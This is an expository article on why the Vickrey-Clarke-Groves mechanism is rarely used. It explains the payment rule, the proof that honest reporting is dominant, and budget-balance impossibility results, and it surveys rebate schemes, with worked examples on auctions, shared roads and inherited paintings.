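# Why VCG Mechanisms Are Hard to Implement in Practice

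## How the VCG mechanism works and what it guarantees

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a rule for making a collective decision when each person alone knows what the possible outcomes are worth to them. An organiser asks everyone to report those values, picks the outcome with the highest total, and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. The decision might concern which companies get which radio licences, what to build on an empty lot, or how a firm divides a scarce resource among its plants. No participant can do better than to report honestly, whatever the others report, and when everyone is honest, the chosen outcome has the highest total value available. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out parts of it separately between 1961 and 1973.

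Organisers seldom use the VCG mechanism. Ausubel and Milgrom (2006) called practical applications "rare at best" in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, knew of nobody who had used the general version, as opposed to its simplest special cases, in real commerce. Many of the reasons trace back to some assumption behind the few-line proof that participants can do no better than to report their values honestly.

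### The setting

A group faces a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Participant i's value for outcome x, written vᵢ(x), is the most money i would pay to have it. The standard theory makes two assumptions about these values.

The first assumption is that values are private, meaning each participant knows their own value and would not change it on learning what the others know. A collector who wants a painting for the living room roughly fits this assumption. An oil company bidding for a drilling tract does not, because a rival's geological survey would change the company's estimate of the tract's value.

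The other assumption is quasilinear utility, which means that a participant's payoff is the value of what they get minus what they pay, and no budget limits the payment. A licence worth 100 and bought for 60 gives a payoff of 40, as does a licence worth 1,040 and bought for 1,000. A payment from one person to another then lowers one payoff and raises the other by the same amount, so the total payoff depends only on the outcome. This total is called welfare, and it equals the sum of everyone's values for the chosen outcome before any payments. A rule is efficient if it maximises welfare.

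The organiser cannot observe people's values and must rely on reports that may be false. People exaggerate if they pay nothing and understate if they pay what they report. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, calculated how much bidders understate in the ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. When N bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each should bid (N − 1)/N of their value, which is half against one rival and nine tenths against nine. To bid well, a bidder must know how many rivals there are and how much they are likely to value the item. When the bidders differ from one another in ways they all know about, the item can go to someone who values it less than another bidder does.

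### The rule and the payment

Two quantities are enough to state the VCG payment. Let c be the outcome with the highest total reported value. Let V₋ᵢ(x) be the total value that everyone except i reports for outcome x, and let W₋ᵢ be the highest total that these others could have reached if i had not taken part. Participant i then pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − V₋ᵢ(c).

Each participant i pays the highest total welfare the others could achieve without i, minus their total welfare under the chosen outcome. A participant whose presence does not affect the others' total welfare pays nothing.

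With a single item for sale, the formula reduces to the second-price auction. If the highest bid is 10 and the next is 8, the other bidders would get a total value of 8 without the winner and get 0 with the winner, so the winner pays the difference, 8. The losers pay nothing, because removing any one of them would not change who gets the item.

The same calculation applies to group decisions where nothing is for sale. Suppose three households must choose between a park and a car park on an empty lot. The first values the park at 50, and the other two value the car park at 30 and 10. The park wins by 50 to 40. The first household pays 40, the value the other two would have got from the car park if it had not taken part, and the other two pay nothing. The money has to leave the group, because households that expected a share of it would overstate their losses.

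Rothkopf describes an equivalent procedure that is often easier to compute. Each winner pays what it bid, minus a refund equal to the amount its bids added to the total. The organiser finds the refund by solving the allocation problem again without that bidder.

### A worked example

Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two identical items and two bidders. Bidder 1 bids 12 for one item and 13 for both. Bidder 2 bids 12 for one item and 20 for both.

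The total value is 13 if bidder 1 takes both items, 20 if bidder 2 takes both, and 12 + 12 = 24 if each takes one, so each wins one item.

- Bidder 1's payment: without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have taken both items, worth 20. At the chosen outcome bidder 2 has one item, worth 12. Bidder 1 pays 20 − 12 = 8.
- Bidder 2's payment: without bidder 2, bidder 1 would have taken both items, worth 13, and now has one, worth 12. Bidder 2 pays 13 − 12 = 1.

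The refund method gives the same prices. Bidder 1's bids raise the total from 20 to 24, so bidder 1 gets a refund of 4 on a bid of 12 and pays 8. Bidder 2's bids raise it from 13 to 24, so bidder 2 gets a refund of 11 on a bid of 12 and pays 1. The seller collects 9, and if the bids are honest, the bidders' payoffs are 4 and 11.

So two people who made the same bid for the same good pay 8 and 1, which some regard as unfair. Bidder 1 pays 8 because a second item would have been worth 8 more to bidder 2, and bidder 2 pays 1 because a second item would have been worth only 1 more to bidder 1. Bidders don't compete against their own demand for a second item, so the one who wants more faces weaker competition and pays less. Vickrey listed discrimination in favour of larger traders among the objections to his own scheme.

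If the bids of 12 and 13 are bidder 1's true values, bidder 1 cannot gain by bidding lower or higher. Its report affects which items it wins, but the price of any given set of items depends only on bidder 2's report. A bid of 9 for one item would still win it at a price of 8, since 9 + 12 = 21 beats 20. A bid of 7 would lose the item, since 7 + 12 = 19 falls short of 20, and bidder 1's payoff would drop from 4 to zero. A bid of 25 for the pair would win both items at a price of 20, but the pair is worth only 13 to bidder 1.

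### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other whatever the rest of the participants do. To prove that honesty is dominant here, fix the others' reports in any way at all, honest or not. If the organiser chooses outcome c, participant i's payoff is the true value of c minus the payment:

vᵢ(c) − pᵢ = vᵢ(c) + V₋ᵢ(c) − W₋ᵢ.

The last term does not depend on anything i reports, so i wants the organiser to choose the outcome x that maximises vᵢ(x) + V₋ᵢ(x). The organiser maximises i's reported value plus V₋ᵢ(x). If i reports vᵢ truthfully, the two objectives are the same, and the organiser picks the outcome i wants. No other report can lead to a better outcome for i. If everyone reports honestly, the organiser also maximises true welfare, so the outcome is efficient.

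The proof depends on each assumption. Quasilinear utility allows value and money to be added together, which is not possible for a bidder with a fixed budget. Private values keep vᵢ fixed while the others' reports vary. If i's value depended on what the others knew, i's best report could depend on whether their reports were true, so truth-telling would no longer be guaranteed to be best. The organiser must also find the exact maximum, because otherwise i may be able to steer the organiser to a better outcome by lying. Finally, the proof considers only one participant changing one report while W₋ᵢ stays fixed, so it does not rule out two bidders lowering each other's payments by lying together, or one bidder paying less by entering under two names.

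The dominance is weak, meaning that a false report can sometimes leave a bidder no worse off than a true one. In the example, bidder 1 could report 19 for the pair instead of 13. Each bidder would still win one item and bidder 1 would still pay 8, but bidder 2's price would rise from 1 to 7. Vickrey noticed that traders who were fairly sure where the price would settle could distort the rest of their reports, helping or harming others with no direct gain or loss to themselves. The lie is risky only because bidder 1 does not know what bidder 2 will report. If bidder 2 had offered 6 for one item and 6 for both, bidder 1 would have won the pair for 6 by reporting 19, for a payoff of 7. By reporting truthfully, bidder 1 would have won one item for free, for a payoff of 12.

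Two smaller guarantees follow from the choice of W₋ᵢ. An honest participant's payoff equals the amount by which their presence raises total welfare. In an ordinary auction this is never negative, so honest participants never lose by taking part, a property called voluntary participation. The payment is never negative either, because the others could always have had the chosen outcome without i. That argument fails when participants supply goods. If a seller stays away, their goods are unavailable and the others are worse off, so the mechanism pays the seller. In a market with both buyers and sellers, VCG typically pays out more than it takes in.

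Ausubel and Milgrom point to two advantages of giving bidders a dominant strategy, compared with a rule that only leads them to a predictable pattern of bidding. Bidders have no reason to spend money finding out about their rivals, and the organiser can forecast the outcome more reliably, because the forecast does not depend on what bidders believe about each other. Vickrey had made much the same case for the second-price auction, in which a bidder needs to consider only what the article is worth to them. A dominant strategy makes it easier to decide how to bid, but bidders must still work out their own values, which can be an enormous task when many items are for sale.

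### Where the mechanism came from

Vickrey built on the economist Abba Lerner's suggestion that a state agency might correct markets with too few traders. He imagined an agency that buys the whole supply of a commodity and resells it, and so needs truthful supply and demand curves from traders who have reason to misreport them. He proposed paying a seller, for each successive unit, the price that would have cleared the market if that seller had stopped at that unit, and charging buyers by a corresponding rule. No trader could then gain directly by misreporting. Vickrey recognized that the agency would run a loss, and thought it "highly doubtful" that the full scheme could ever be justified given the cost of raising public money. He was more hopeful about the sale of a single object, for which he proposed a second-price sealed-bid auction.

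A decade later, Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, addressed goods that everyone enjoys together, such as defence or clean air, where people have an incentive to understate their demand and let others pay. Society first assigns each person a share of the cost. Each person then pays a two-part charge. The fixed part depends on the assigned share and the others' reported demand, but not on the person's own. The variable part depends on how far the person's reported demand moves output from the level that the others' demands and the assigned share would have produced. Each person therefore faces the cost that changing the decision imposes on everyone else. Total contributions always cover the cost of supply and usually exceed it.

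Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considers a conglomerate whose head must coordinate divisions. The division managers know things the head does not, and may profit from sending false information. Groves first looks at two familiar pay schemes. Paying a wage only for correct decisions requires the head to know what the correct decisions were. Giving managers a share of total profit requires less knowledge, but it spreads the cost of one manager's mistake over everyone. In Groves's own scheme, each manager keeps their division's profit and also receives the profit the head expects the other divisions to make, given all the messages, minus a constant that works like a franchise fee. Each manager's interest then matches the whole firm's, even though the head never checks whether the messages are accurate.

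Groves proved that honest messages are each manager's best choice when the other managers are also honest, assuming that the divisions' observations are statistically independent. This result is weaker than dominance. The economist Bengt Holmström credits Clarke with the first proof of dominance for public goods, in the special case where a single number describes a person's preferences. He credits Groves and Martin Loeb with the general proof in 1975.

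Groves' constant leads to a whole family of mechanisms. A Groves payment has the form

pᵢ = hᵢ − V₋ᵢ(c),

where hᵢ can be any amount that does not depend on i's own report. The proof of dominance works for every member of the family, since all it requires of the term W₋ᵢ is that i cannot influence it. If hᵢ is zero, the organiser pays each participant the others' whole reported value. In the two-item example that would mean handing 12 to each bidder along with the item. The VCG mechanism is the member with hᵢ = W₋ᵢ, a choice known as the Clarke pivot rule. The Brown University lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* derive this choice from two further requirements: participants should not lose by taking part, and the organiser should not pay them to do so.

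### Why there is no way around Groves payments

For most purposes, only Groves payments keep honesty dominant and the outcome efficient, so an organiser who dislikes them can't switch to another formula without losing one of those properties. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved this in 1977 for cases where participants may have any values at all, or any continuous ones. Their argument relied on that wide range of possible values, but Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that narrowing the range does little to make other payments possible.

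His condition concerns the domain, the set of value functions that a participant could have. The domain is smoothly connected if a differentiable path within it joins any two value functions. (There is also a technical bound on how fast values change along the path.) On every such domain, if the organiser chooses efficient outcomes, only Groves payment rules make honesty a dominant strategy. Every convex domain qualifies, because blending two value functions in changing proportions gives the path. So the result covers the set of all continuous functions, the set of all concave functions and even the smaller set of all concave quadratic functions.

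Any payment rule can be written as a Groves payment plus a leftover term. Suppose the leftover varied with i's own report somewhere along the path. If i's true values lay at that point, i could shift the report slightly in the favourable direction, and the change in the leftover would bring a gain proportional to the size of the lie. The loss from the slightly wrong outcome would be much smaller, because truthful reporting maximises total value and a small move away from a smooth maximum barely lowers it. For a small enough lie, the gain would exceed the loss, so truthful reporting would no longer be i's best strategy. The leftover must therefore be constant along the path. Since a path joins every pair of value functions, the leftover is the same for all of them, and the rule is a Groves rule.

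One kind of exception arises when total value has a sharp peak. Holmström constructed a case in which a participant's value function has a kink exactly at the efficient decision, so even a tiny lie causes a loss proportional to its size. The organiser can then add to the payment a small term that rises with the participant's own report, and truthful reporting is still the participant's best strategy.

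A gap in the set of possible values can also let the organiser charge more than VCG does without tempting anyone to lie. Suppose values come only in whole numbers, the best rival bid for a single item is 8, and ties go to the rival. A winner must then value the item at 9 or more, so the organiser can charge 8.50 instead of 8. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example with a wider gap. The auctioneer knows that a bidder wants either item A or item B, never both, and values the wanted one at 4 or more. The bidder offers 5 for A, while one rival bids 3 for B and another bids 1 for A. VCG charges the bidder 1. A different Groves rule, which uses the auctioneer's knowledge to raise hᵢ, charges 2. But with those rival bids, the auctioneer can charge 4 for whichever item the bidder wins. The bidder cannot gain by lying,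 because no permitted report lowers the price of the item the bidder wants. This last rule is outside the Groves family, because the amount it adds to a plain Groves payment depends on which item the bidder asked for.

Such exceptions depend on the organiser knowing in advance that certain values are impossible. Even then, a gap between possible values does not always create an exception. Prasad and colleagues describe an auction in which bidders' values either all cluster around a high figure or all cluster around a low one. There is a gap between the clusters, but the other bidders' reports show which cluster applies, and the uniqueness theorem still holds within it.

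On an ordinary domain, an organiser who insists on efficiency and dominant-strategy honesty can adjust only the terms hᵢ. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if losing bidders must also neither pay nor receive anything, VCG is the only possible rule, provided that a bidder could value every item at zero. Holmström considered his theorem a negative result because Groves payments need not sum to zero, and the theorem rules out any other formula whose payments would. An organiser who wants balanced payments, more revenue or easier computation must usually accept some inefficient outcomes, settle for a weaker guarantee of honesty, drop another guarantee such as voluntary participation, or work in a narrower setting.

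A weaker requirement is that honesty be each bidder's best reply on average, given correct beliefs about the others. Ausubel and Milgrom show that even then, each bidder's expected payment is the same as under VCG if values are independent draws from a smoothly connected domain, the outcome is always efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. The weaker requirement does let the organiser shift payments between cases, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet used that freedom in the 1970s to overcome some of the drawbacks of Groves payments.

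*Endogenous shareholding auctions* (Mackenzie and Trudeau, 2026) looks for efficient auctions in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy and no bidder would prefer another bidder's outcome. It considers only Groves mechanisms because, by the theorem, no others are both efficient and dominant-strategy honest. In its model, each bidder wants one unit of an identical good. When the units already exist, VCG is the only such auction that also leaves nobody worse off for taking part. When the units have yet to be produced, auctions that return part of the profit to the bidders can also qualify, but only if marginal costs take at least three different values.

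### What the guarantees assume

Taken together, the proofs rest on a number of premises about the people involved and about the circumstances of the decision:

- Someone outside the group can absorb the surplus money or cover the shortfall.
- The organiser cares about total value and can live with low revenue.
- Participants can work out and report a value for every possible outcome. For a sale of n separate items that can mean 2ⁿ − 1 different bundles.
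- The organiser can compute the exact optimum, once with everybody included and again without each winner.
- Each participant acts alone and under one name, and the organiser applies the rule honestly.
- Nobody has a binding budget, nobody's value depends on what others know, and the decision stands apart from later ones.
- Participants recognise that honesty is their best strategy, and nobody will use the values they reveal against them afterwards.

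## Why the payments cannot be made to sum to zero

Welfare leaves out payments, which is harmless as long as every payment goes to someone whose gain also counts. Under the VCG mechanism, the participants' payments seldom sum to zero, so someone outside the group must take the surplus or cover the shortfall, and often no such person exists.

Budget balance means that the payments among the participants sum to exactly zero. The weaker condition of no deficit allows a surplus but never requires the organiser to add money. Revenue is what a seller who is not a bidder receives for goods and may keep.

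When the owner of a painting sells it in a second-price auction, the owner keeps the winner's payment, so no money is wasted. Suppose instead that several heirs own the painting jointly and use the same auction to decide who gets it. Nobody outside the family has a claim to the payment, but heirs who expected a share of it would have a reason to push the price up. If the money leaves the family, the loss is large. With two heirs whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher value averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. The auction therefore gives the family an average net gain of 1/3, while a coin toss would give them 1/2 with no payment. With four heirs, the auction's net gain drops to 1/5, while drawing lots still yields 1/2.

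### A project that costs more to decide than it is worth

Three neighbours must decide whether to build a road. After each pays a fixed share of the construction cost, the road is worth 30 to the first, 20 to the second and −40 to the third, because of noise and lost garden. These values sum to 10, so building is efficient.

Without the first neighbour, the other two would have a total value of −20 and would not build. The first neighbour therefore imposes a loss of 20 on them and pays 20. By the same reasoning, the second pays 10. The third pays nothing, because the others would have built the road anyway. The mechanism collects 30, but the decision to build is worth only 10 to the group. If the money leaves the group, the neighbours are together 20 worse off than if nobody had proposed a road.

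Sharing the 30 equally would give the third neighbour a reason to exaggerate. If the third neighbour claimed a loss of 49 instead of 40, the road would still be built, since the total would still be positive, at 1, but the others' payments would rise to 29 and 19. The fund would grow from 30 to 48, and the third neighbour's share from 10 to 16.

The third neighbour also loses 40 compared with having no road. Whether this breaks voluntary participation depends on what happens if they stay out. If the other two can build anyway, staying out would not have prevented the loss, but it would have if the road crosses the third neighbour's land and needs their consent. The VCG payment changes in that case, because without the third neighbour there is no road and the other two get nothing. Building is worth 50 to them, so the third neighbour receives 50.

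| Neighbour | Value of the road | Pays if the others can impose it | Payoff | Pays if the third can refuse | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Third | −40 | 0 | −40 | −50 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | −20 | −20 | 30 |

With a right of refusal, everybody gains and honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the organiser must cover a deficit of 20. The same road produces a surplus of 30 when the group can build it without everyone's consent.

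### The Green–Laffont impossibility

In a Groves payment, pᵢ = hᵢ − V₋ᵢ(c), the organiser can choose any hᵢ that does not depend on i's own report. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the late 1970s that this freedom is usually not enough to make the payments sum to zero.

To see why, add up the payments of all n participants. Each person's value for the chosen outcome appears in everyone else's V₋ᵢ(c), so it appears n − 1 times in the sum. Writing W for the highest total welfare that the reports allow, the sum of the payments is

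h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ − (n − 1)W.

The payments sum to zero only if (n − 1)W = h₁ + … + hₙ for every possible set of reports. The organiser therefore has to write (n − 1)W as a sum of n terms, where the i-th term does not depend on person i's report.

With two people, Groves payments can sum to zero for all values only if W(v₁, v₂) equals a function of v₁ alone plus a function of v₂ alone. This can be tested by choosing a high and a low value for each person, adding W for the two cases where both are high or both are low, and subtracting W for the two mixed cases. If W is such a sum, the result is zero, because each function appears once with a plus and once with a minus at each value. Suppose two people are bidding for one item that each values at 1 or 2. W is 1 if both values are 1 and 2 otherwise, so the test gives 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, and no Groves payments sum to zero for every combination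 of values. With n people, the same test uses all 2ⁿ combinations of high and low values, with alternating signs.

If 1 and 2 are the only possible values, an organiser can balance the payments with a rule outside the Groves family. The higher bidder takes the item and pays the other 0.75, and a coin toss settles ties with no payment. A bidder who values the item at 1 and faces a rival reporting 2 gets 0.75 by being honest and an average of 0.50 by claiming 2 and tossing the coin. Honesty is also better in the other three cases, so it is a dominant strategy, the outcome is efficient and the payments balance. This works only because no values between 1 and 2 are possible. If the bidders' values can lie anywhere from 1 to 2, Holmström's theorem leaves only Groves payments, and the four combinations in the test are still possible. No efficient rule can then combine exact balance with honesty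 as a dominant strategy.

According to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), the result essentially implies that in many settings no Groves mechanism can balance the budget, although Green and Laffont mainly had public goods in mind. Balance is possible in some domains. The standard example is the quadratic case, which goes back to Groves and Loeb's *Incentives and public inputs* (1975). Suppose a public good can have any size x, and each person values it at θᵢx − x²/2, where only θᵢ is private. The best size is the average of the θᵢ, and welfare at that size is (θ₁ + … + θₙ)²/2n. Expanding this gives only squares and products of two people's numbers. With three or more people, each term leaves out at least one person, and the organiser can put it into that person's hᵢ. With two people, the product θ₁θ₂ leaves out nobody, so balance fails.

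The quadratic case requires the organiser to know everyone's preferences exactly, apart from one number. In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard built a more general scheme on this case. People announce a parameter of a quadratic approximation to their true preferences (Healy and Jain 2017, *Generalized Groves–Ledyard mechanisms*). The budget balances and the equilibrium outcomes are efficient, but each person's best announcement now depends on what the others announce.

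Balancing the payments is also easy if the organiser already knows one participant's values. W then does not depend on that person's report, so their own term can be set to offset whatever the others pay. An ordinary auction has no budget problem because the seller, counted as a participant, has no private information about what the goods are worth to them and can collect all the money without distorting anything. A group of neighbours or joint heirs usually includes no one whose values are already known.

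How much the impossibility matters depends on the alternatives. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) finds it "not too restrictive" when many people take part. Rebates that don't depend on the recipient's own report can also return part of a surplus. A deficit is harder to deal with because rebates can't cover it.

### Buyers and sellers

Deficits appear when some participants can withhold something the others need. Vickrey looked for cheaper versions of his loss-making marketing agency, but every change he considered either relied on outside knowledge of the right price or again gave traders a direct reason to misreport. Ausubel and Milgrom regard the need for a subsidy as the main point of his article.

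The problem arises even with one buyer and one seller. Suppose the seller values a house at 40 and the buyer values it at 100, so the efficient outcome is a sale. The buyer's presence deprives the seller of a house worth 40, so the buyer pays 40. The seller's presence lets the buyer get a house worth 100, so the seller receives 100. The sale creates a gain of 60, and the VCG mechanism gives that full amount to each trader because neither can trade without the other. This leaves a shortfall of 60, equal to the gain from trade.

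D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet used a weaker requirement, that honesty be each person's best reply on average. This allows a mechanism to be efficient with payments that sum to zero, provided nobody can refuse to take part. But their mechanism can leave some people expecting to lose, and a seller with a valuable house would rather keep it than take part at an expected loss.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

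Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even the weaker form of honesty does not make efficient trade possible when both sides must agree to take part. Their seller owns a single object, and each trader knows their own value for it but treats the other's as random. They asked for a mechanism with four properties:

- Honest reporting is each trader's best reply on average, when the other trader is honest.
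- Each trader, after learning their own value, expects at least to break even. A trader may still lose in particular cases.
- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- The seller receives what the buyer pays, with no outside money.

No such mechanism exists if the two values are independent, each has positive probability density throughout its own interval, and the two intervals overlap. The result assumes that the traders care only about the object and expected money. It covers haggling, sealed offers and any other procedure, because a coordinator could ask both traders for their values and then carry out what they would have done in the original game. Traders who had no reason to change their behaviour in that game have no reason to lie to the coordinator.

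The intervals must overlap because otherwise one price works for everyone. If the seller's value is always below 5 and the buyer's always above 6, they can trade at 5.50 without revealing their values. The density condition is also necessary. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with equal chance. A fixed price of 2 produces a sale when the values are 1 and 3, the only case in which a trade is worthwhile. If values between these points have even a small positive density, a fixed price misses some worthwhile trades, and no other mechanism produces every worthwhile trade either.

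The theorem also depends on its assumption about money. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. So the theorem applies better to traders whose stakes are small relative to their wealth than to a family selling its only house.

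The number of traders and the initial ownership also matter. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because each trader then has little influence over the price and little reason to misreport. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that two partners who each own half of an object can allocate it efficiently without a subsidy, because a partner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to misreport in one direction.

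### Why no other mechanism does better

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved their theorem by direct calculation. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) gives a shorter proof that starts from VCG and also explains why so many efficient mechanisms run a deficit.

If two mechanisms choose the same outcomes and both make honesty the best reply on average, a participant's expected payoffs in them can differ only by a constant that does not depend on the participant's value. This holds if participants' values are independent and each person's set of possible values has no gaps. The outcome rule therefore fixes how expected payoffs rise with a person's value, and the organiser can only raise or lower the whole payoff schedule by a fixed amount.

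Voluntary participation limits how little each participant can be left with. For each participant, Krishna and Perry find the most reluctant type, the value at which the participant has least to gain from joining. They then adjust the VCG payments so that this type is exactly indifferent between joining and staying out. Any other efficient mechanism that respects honesty and voluntary participation must give the most reluctant type at least as much, and by the constant-difference fact it must give every other type at least as much too. Because the outcomes are the same, participants can get more only by paying less. The adjusted VCG mechanism therefore collects the most money on average of all these mechanisms, and if it runs an expected deficit, so do all the others. Krishna and Perry also prove the converse: if it breaks even or better on average, some efficient mechanism that meets the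 same conditions balances the budget exactly in every case.

In bilateral trade with both values between 0 and 1, the most reluctant seller values the object at 1 and the most reluctant buyer values it at 0. Neither can gain from trading, and VCG gives each a gain of zero, so its payments need no adjustment. In any sale, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value, which leaves a deficit equal to the difference. The expected deficit is therefore positive, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem follows.

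The same reasoning separates easy budget problems from hard ones. When a firm divides scarce resources among its divisions, no division owns them beforehand, the most reluctant division is one that values them at zero, and VCG collects a surplus, so an efficient and balanced mechanism must exist. Financing a public project is harder. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and two towns value it at 70 and 60. Each town pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, so the first pays 100 − 60 = 40 and the second pays 100 − 70 = 30. Together they pay 70, which leaves a shortfall of 30, again equal to the whole net gain. Krishna and Perry show that no efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can always cover the cost of such a project if there is any chance that it is worth more than it costs. Clarke's tax covers the cost, but only by assigning cost shares that people cannot refuse.

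Charging people only the cost they add can also create a deficit outside public projects. In *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, Eriksen and Kazempour (2026) studied a Danish intermediary that pools electricity customers so that their forecasting errors partly cancel. Pooling cut the cost of those errors by 10% for 19 consumers in 2024. They analysed a rule, related to but distinct from VCG, that charges each consumer the amount by which their presence raises the group's cost. This rule leaves the intermediary with a deficit unless the costs meet a particular condition.

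### How much trade is lost

Suppose the buyer's and the seller's values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by d with density 1 − d, so the expected gain from efficient trade is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In every sale, the VCG deficit equals the gain from trade, so the expected deficit, which an outsider would have to cover, is also 1/6. By Krishna and Perry's result, no efficient mechanism can have a smaller expected deficit. Myerson and Satterthwaite derived the same minimum subsidy from their own formula.

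Without a subsidy, the traders have to forgo some worthwhile sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure, the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's must average at least 1/2 across completed sales. Under efficient trade it would average only 1/3, so the procedure has to drop the sales with the smallest gains. The best balanced mechanism allows a sale only when the gap d is at least 1/4, which rules out about 44% of the worthwhile sales. Integrating d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1 gives an expected gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6.

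Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a bargaining game that can reach this limit. The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. If both were honest, every worthwhile sale would take place. But in equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52, a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they don't trade. With these strategies, trade happens exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so no other voluntary and unsubsidised procedure yields a higher expected gain.

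Trade is even less efficient when an intermediary wants a profit. A broker who controls access between the two traders maximizes profit by allowing a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. This rule captures only half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of those gains.

### Who pays for the deficit

A government could keep every trade efficient by paying the subsidy, but Rothkopf objects that the money would have to come from a tax or an overhead charge, which distorts decisions elsewhere, and that the claim of efficiency leaves out this cost. He accepts Krishna and Perry's result that VCG needs the smallest subsidy of any perfectly efficient process. As far as he knew in 2007, though, nobody had ruled out that a slightly inefficient process with lower taxes would do better overall, and he thought it reasonable to assume that the best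 answer involves a compromise. The problem arises wherever both sides of a market bid, as in proposals for electricity markets in which generators and users trade through a grid operator.

In the uniform example, suppose that raising 1 in tax destroys 0.20 of value elsewhere in the economy. Efficient trade yields gains of 0.167 but needs a subsidy of 0.167, and raising that subsidy destroys 0.033, which leaves a net gain of 0.133. The unsubsidised mechanism yields 0.141. The two net gains are equal when the tax destroys 5/32 of what it raises, about 16 cents on the dollar. Myerson and Satterthwaite's method also gives the best compromise at this 0.20 rate. It allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/7, needs a subsidy of about 0.052, and nets 0.147. Fully efficient trade is the best policy only if raising the subsidy destroys no value.

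## Ways to bring the payments into balance

A family dividing an inheritance cannot cover a deficit out of taxes, as a government can, and does not want to lose a surplus. Groups like this have to change the mechanism, and each change weakens one of VCG's guarantees. Suppose three heirs jointly own a painting that they value at 9, 6 and 1. VCG gives it to the first heir for 6. If the 6 leaves the family, the heirs together keep only 3 of the 9 that the painting is worth to the first heir.

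### Returning part of the money

Giving each heir a third of the 6 would reward exaggeration, as equal sharing did with the neighbours' road, so an heir's rebate must not depend on that heir's own report. In the Groves formula, such a rebate lowers hᵢ.

In 1997 the economist Martin Bailey proposed paying each of n participants 1/n of the revenue that VCG would have raised without them. Without the first heir, the bids of 6 and 1 would have raised 1, so the first heir gets 1/3. Without the second, the bids of 9 and 1 would also have raised 1, so the second gets 1/3. Without the third, the revenue would still have been 6, so the third gets 2. The rebates return 8/3 of the 6 collected, leaving 10/3, and raise the heirs' total payoff from 3 to 17/3.

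When a single item is for sale, these rebates never exceed the revenue, because removing a bidder never raises the price. When bidders want bundles, removing a bidder can raise the revenue, and then Bailey's rebates can create a deficit. The computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo avoided this in 2006 by paying each participant 1/n of the lowest revenue that could result from any report they might make, given the others' reports. For the painting, Cavallo's rebates are the same as Bailey's.

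With n heirs, the money left over after rebates is 2/n of the gap between the second- and third-highest bids. For four heirs whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this averages 0.1. The family then keeps 0.7 on average, compared with 0.2 under plain VCG and 0.5 from drawing lots. With only two heirs the rebates are zero, because removing either one leaves no competition and so no revenue. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, notes that no other rebate improves on the Vickrey auction for two people. Two heirs therefore still do better on average by tossing a coin.

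### The smallest possible waste

With n bidders, Bailey's and Cavallo's rebates do worst when the third-highest bid is zero, because the bidders then lose 2/n of the revenue. *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions* (Guo and Conitzer, 2009) derives the rebates with the smallest worst-case loss, which Moulin found independently.

Lecture slides by Guo (2009) on that work show how a correction can improve the simple rebates. Suppose two more heirs join, both of whom value the painting at 0, so the bids are 9, 6, 1, 0 and 0. Each heir first receives a third of the second-highest bid among the others. That bid is 6 for the three lowest heirs and 1 for the two highest, so the rebates total 6.67, which is 0.67 too much. The correction subtracts a third of the third-highest bid among the others from each rebate. That bid is 1 for the last two heirs and 0 for everyone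 else, so the correction removes exactly the excess, and the family gets back the full 6.

But the correction removes too much if the fourth-highest bid is positive. Had the second, third and fourth bids all been 6, the family would have got nothing back. A further term can add some of this money back, but it adds too much and needs its own correction, and so on down the list of bids. The best rebates balance these errors. With five bidders, each receives 11/45 of the second-highest bid among the others, minus 1/9 of the third-highest, plus 1/15 of the fourth-highest. For the bids above, the rebates total 4.67, compared with 4 under Bailey's rule.

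When n bidders compete for a single item, these rebates leave at most (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) of the revenue undistributed. When n is large, each additional bidder roughly halves this maximum.

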